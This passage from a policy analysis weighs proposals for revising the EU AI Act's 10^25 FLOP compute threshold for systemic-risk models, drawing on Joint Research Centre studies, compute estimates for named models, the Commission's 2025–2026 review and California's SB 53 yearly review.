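Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, give two further reasons for raising the threshold. The first is that the regulator has limited capacity. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. The second is that society adapts, so a model that is dangerous when it first appears may become less so once defenders have similar tools or institutions have prepared for the harm.

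Adaptation is the hardest of these pressures to measure, and it varies by risk. Software companies can fix the flaws that a model helps attackers find, sometimes within days. Building defences against a new pathogen takes far longer. A single compute figure can't reflect both rates of adaptation, so evidence that society had adapted to one danger would not justify removing the duties that address the other. Erben and colleagues suggest the more practical test of raising the figure if evaluations of the models it covers keep finding minimal risk. The AI Office has been able to demand access for its own evaluations only since August 2026, and it has not published any results.

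### The proposals

#### Raise the figure to 10^26 FLOP

Erben and colleagues recommend a threshold of 10^26 because they think 10^25 covers too many older models. CCIA, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, also wants a higher threshold, but its statement quoted in Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* doesn't give a number. A threshold of 10^26 would also match the figures in California, New York and South Korea, so a developer could plan around one number.

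A threshold of 10^26 FLOP may be too high for the study's aim of covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models, since only three models have public compute estimates above it. According to a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic has stated that its frontier models mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and often considerably less. According to a reply to the post, the statement covers most but not all of the Claude models released in 2026, so the largest could still exceed the threshold.

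Even so, this is a serious problem for the proposal. The statement suggests that secrecy only partly explains why so few models are known to exceed 10^26. At least one leading developer has built very capable models with less compute than forecasters expected.

Erben and colleagues respond to the general worry that a threshold will miss some models by noting that it need not be perfect, since the Commission can designate models below it. That was a reasonable answer in 2025. But the Commission has yet to publish a designation, and if it raised the threshold to 10^26, it might have to designate several of the world's leading models one by one.

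#### Keep 10^25 and let providers contest it

The Commission has followed this course by default. One advantage of an overly broad presumption is that the provider of a wrongly included model has the evidence and the motive to correct the mistake.

However, this approach requires the regulator to spend time on the models that matter least. If the providers of 50 older models contested the presumption and each case took one official a month, the work would take more than four person-years, over a tenth of the evaluation unit's annual capacity.

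The Commission could reduce the work without changing the figure by publishing a capability score below which it would normally accept a challenge. Most cases would then need only a short check. Putting the score in its guidelines would be quicker than adopting a delegated act, though the guidelines could not bind the courts.

#### Tie the figure to the largest known run

Erben and colleagues also consider a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the largest known training run. It would keep pace with the industry without a political decision each time. Kumar and Manning's 2025 forecast suggests that it would also keep the regulator's workload steady. They expected a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run between 2025 and 2028, but expected the number above any fixed threshold to keep growing.

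The main weakness is that one company's training run would determine every other company's duties. A developer that announced a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP would raise the threshold from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, which might free several of its own smaller models. Erben and colleagues warn about such strategic disclosure and about the uncertainty for developers planning their next model. The threshold could rise above a model's planned training compute while the company is still training it.

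Secrecy about the size of training runs is a further obstacle. The Commission presumably knows more about the largest runs than the public does, because providers must notify it. But if it published a threshold of exactly a tenth of the largest run, anyone could multiply by ten to learn the size of a competitor's run. If it used public estimates instead, the legal threshold would depend on an outside research group's guess.

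Tying the threshold to the general trend in training compute would make it less dependent on a single company, but growth can depart from the trend. Grok 4, released in July 2025, still had the largest known training run 14 months later. If compute had grown four- to five-fold a year, the largest run would have reached between 2.5 and 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. A threshold set at a tenth of that level would have been at least 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Grok-3 and Grok 4 would have been the only models publicly estimated to exceed it.

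It is also unclear whether a delegated act could contain such a formula. Parliament and the Council have the right to object to a new threshold, but they could not object to each later figure the formula produced. A schedule of fixed increases would be legally safer, because both institutions would see each number before the act took effect.

#### Catch a fixed number of models

A law could cover, for example, the 15 models with the most training compute. The AI Office would then know its workload in advance. Erben and colleagues take the number of models as their starting point.

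This works better as a target for setting the threshold than as a legal rule. A provider can calculate its own model's compute, but it can't know where the model will rank without knowing its competitors' plans. The sixteenth model also isn't necessarily safer than the fifteenth. If 30 models became able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, half of them would be exempt from the duties.

#### Review the figure twice a year

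In the summary of their study, Erben and colleagues recommend that the enforcement authority review the threshold every six months, with advice from technical experts. Each review would consider how many models the threshold covers, how much recent models have improved, and how quickly efficiency is rising. To stay accurate until the next review, a new threshold would have to allow for the largest training runs roughly doubling in size.

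In the study's main text, Erben and colleagues prefer a slightly different approach, continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. Providers could time their projects around fixed review dates, and a breakthrough might come just after one. A permanent body could respond sooner and would build up expertise, but developers would have less warning of changes. Erben and colleagues would reduce this problem by publishing forecasts of the likely range and possibly by setting a minimum period between changes, with an emergency procedure for unexpected advances.

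Article 97 makes either version awkward because Parliament or the Council can extend the objection period to six months, so one revision might take effect just as the next review began. A figure proposed at one review and replaced at the next would then have to allow for a year's growth, which is four- or five-fold, instead of six months' growth, which is two-fold. The AI Office could still review the evidence every six months and propose an act only when the figure had become clearly wrong.

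#### Add tests of capability or reach

Other Joint Research Centre studies contain proposals that could be used to revise the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed a combined benchmark score, Vanschoren proposed adding safety tests, and Röttger and colleagues proposed counting monthly users. Raising the compute threshold would be less risky with a capability test in place, because the test could identify an efficiently trained model that fell below the threshold.

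But tests come too late to replace compute as an early indicator. The two kinds of test also need different legal routes, because capability benchmarks fit under Article 51(3), while a more precise measure of reach would go into Annex XIII and guide designation without classifying any model automatically.

#### Lower the figure

Efficiency gains are the argument for lowering the threshold, but no government, trade group or expert in the EU debate appears to be asking for that. Erben and colleagues would lower it only as a last resort. They point out that a lower threshold would cover many older models, so legislators might have to exempt models developed before a certain date.

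Such an exemption would undermine the purpose of the change. If a new model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP is dangerous enough to regulate, an equally capable model from two years earlier is too. The regulator would also struggle to predict its workload. Epoch AI warns that for thresholds far below the frontier, such as 10^23 FLOP, the true number of models could easily be four times its projections. A better way to reach such dangerous models would be to test for the specific danger in models above a modest level of general ability.

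### What each rule would catch now and in a year

Seven models with published estimates show how the rules differ:

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

If the largest training run grows four- to five-fold in a year from Grok 4's level, it will reach 2.0 to 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The next table applies each rule to the same seven models today and a year from now. The row for the 15 largest models uses only public estimates and assumes that the fifteenth-largest run grows as fast as the largest. The last row assumes that the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months.

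| Rule | Figure now (FLOP) | Caught now | Figure in a year (FLOP) | Still caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 10^25 | 10^25 | All but DeepSeek-V3 | 10^25 | The same six |
| Raise to 10^26 | 10^26 | Grok 4, Grok-3, Claude Opus 4 | 10^26 | The same three |
| A tenth of the largest run | 5 × 10^25 | The same three, with Gemini 1.0 Ultra on the line | 2.0 to 2.5 × 10^26 | Grok 4, Grok-3 |
| The 15 largest models | 2 to 3 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1-405B and everything larger; GPT-4 is borderline | 0.8 to 1.5 × 10^26 | Grok 4, Grok-3; Claude Opus 4 is borderline |
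| Hold the ability of late 2023 constant | 4 × 10^23 | All seven | 1.6 × 10^23 | All seven |

Models never drop below a fixed threshold, so the number classed as having systemic risk only grows. If two new models a month cross 10^25 FLOP, as in 2024, the total would rise from about 70 to about 94 in a year. A moving threshold removes older models from the class but can also exclude new ones. For example, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in December 2027 would be above both fixed thresholds but below a moving threshold of a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run.

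Revising the compute threshold alone would still leave some of the four invented models misclassified. Model D, trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, is as capable as model A, the best on the market, but a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover only A. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run's compute would cover both today but only A in a year. Neither threshold would ever cover B, the older model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon.

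A threshold of about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, backed by a capability test, looks like a better compromise than 10^26 alone. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B, which are now far behind, would no longer be presumed to be among the most advanced models, but D still would be. The case for this threshold depends on the capability test, though, because Anthropic's "considerably less" than 10^26 could also mean less than 5 × 10^25.

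### The EU review from 2025 to December 2026

Pressure to change the threshold first came mostly from those who wanted lighter rules. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Doubling it would probably have been enough to exempt the French company Mistral's first Mistral Large model from the systemic-risk rules.

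The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September 2025 at a meeting of the European AI Board, where national representatives coordinate the Act's application. It preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider plan to simplify EU digital law because it could change the threshold on its own. It does not appear to have published what it told the member states.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that simplification package, the Digital Omnibus, but did not include a new threshold. Armangau reported CCIA's complaint that the package "misses critical opportunities to raise the outdated compute threshold". The omission was consistent with the Commission's plan to revise the threshold through a delegated act, but no such act followed.

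According to LexisNexis, an internal Commission note of February 2026 listed the review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, below the procedural rules for enforcement. At the same time, the Commission was postponing new designation criteria, which could cover the models that a higher threshold would exclude.

By April the Commission had still not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Bertuzzi described the question as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market and remain predictable. Companies have reason to want both, since a developer that expects a higher threshold next year may delay a project or spending on security.

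Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus in July 2026 without changing the threshold. But the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), affects the argument about staffing. A new paragraph in Article 64 entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure. The regulation also gives the Office more work, including sole responsibility for supervising many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. Whether the Office has more time for each systemic-risk model will depend on how much money it receives.

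The European Commission says on its website that the threshold is "currently under review", but gives no timetable. The published summaries of two relevant meetings in November don't mention the threshold. Uuk's summary of the AI Board meeting on 18 November covers topics including industrial AI, regulatory sandboxes and prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes discussions on 23 November about evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. Both summaries are short, so officials may still have discussed the threshold at these meetings.

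The official text of Article 51 still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP in late November 2026, and no draft delegated act appears to have been public by early December. Even if the Commission adopted one before the end of the year, it could not take effect before March 2027 unless Parliament and the Council both waived the rest of the objection period.

The politics have also changed since France and Germany made their request. Uuk reports that, after a year of incidents involving AI agents, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked EU leaders to enforce the rules in full and to verify what providers report about their compute. The Commission would now find it awkward to announce that fewer models needed the extra duties, even if the technical case for a higher threshold were sound. That may partly explain the delay, though the Commission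 has not given a reason.

### California's yearly review

California's SB 53 has no equivalent of a delegated act, but it requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether the legislature should update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and as of early December 2026 the department does not appear to have published them.

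The Californian law gives its reviewers more guidance than Article 51(3) gives the Commission. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also consider thresholds in federal law and international standards. These criteria favour a compute figure over a capability test, which comes late and is harder to apply, but they don't indicate what the figure should be.

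Anthropic's statement makes the first review more important. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so most of the Claude models released in 2026 may not qualify. A single larger model would make Anthropic a frontier developer, but the duty to publish a transparency report before deployment would still cover only its frontier models.

Unlike Article 51(3), a yearly deadline forces officials to consider whether to change the threshold. But changing it takes longer in California than in the EU. A California bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, whereas a delegated act can apply three months after the Commission adopts it. South Korea can also move faster than California because its threshold is in a presidential decree, which the government can amend without passing a new law.
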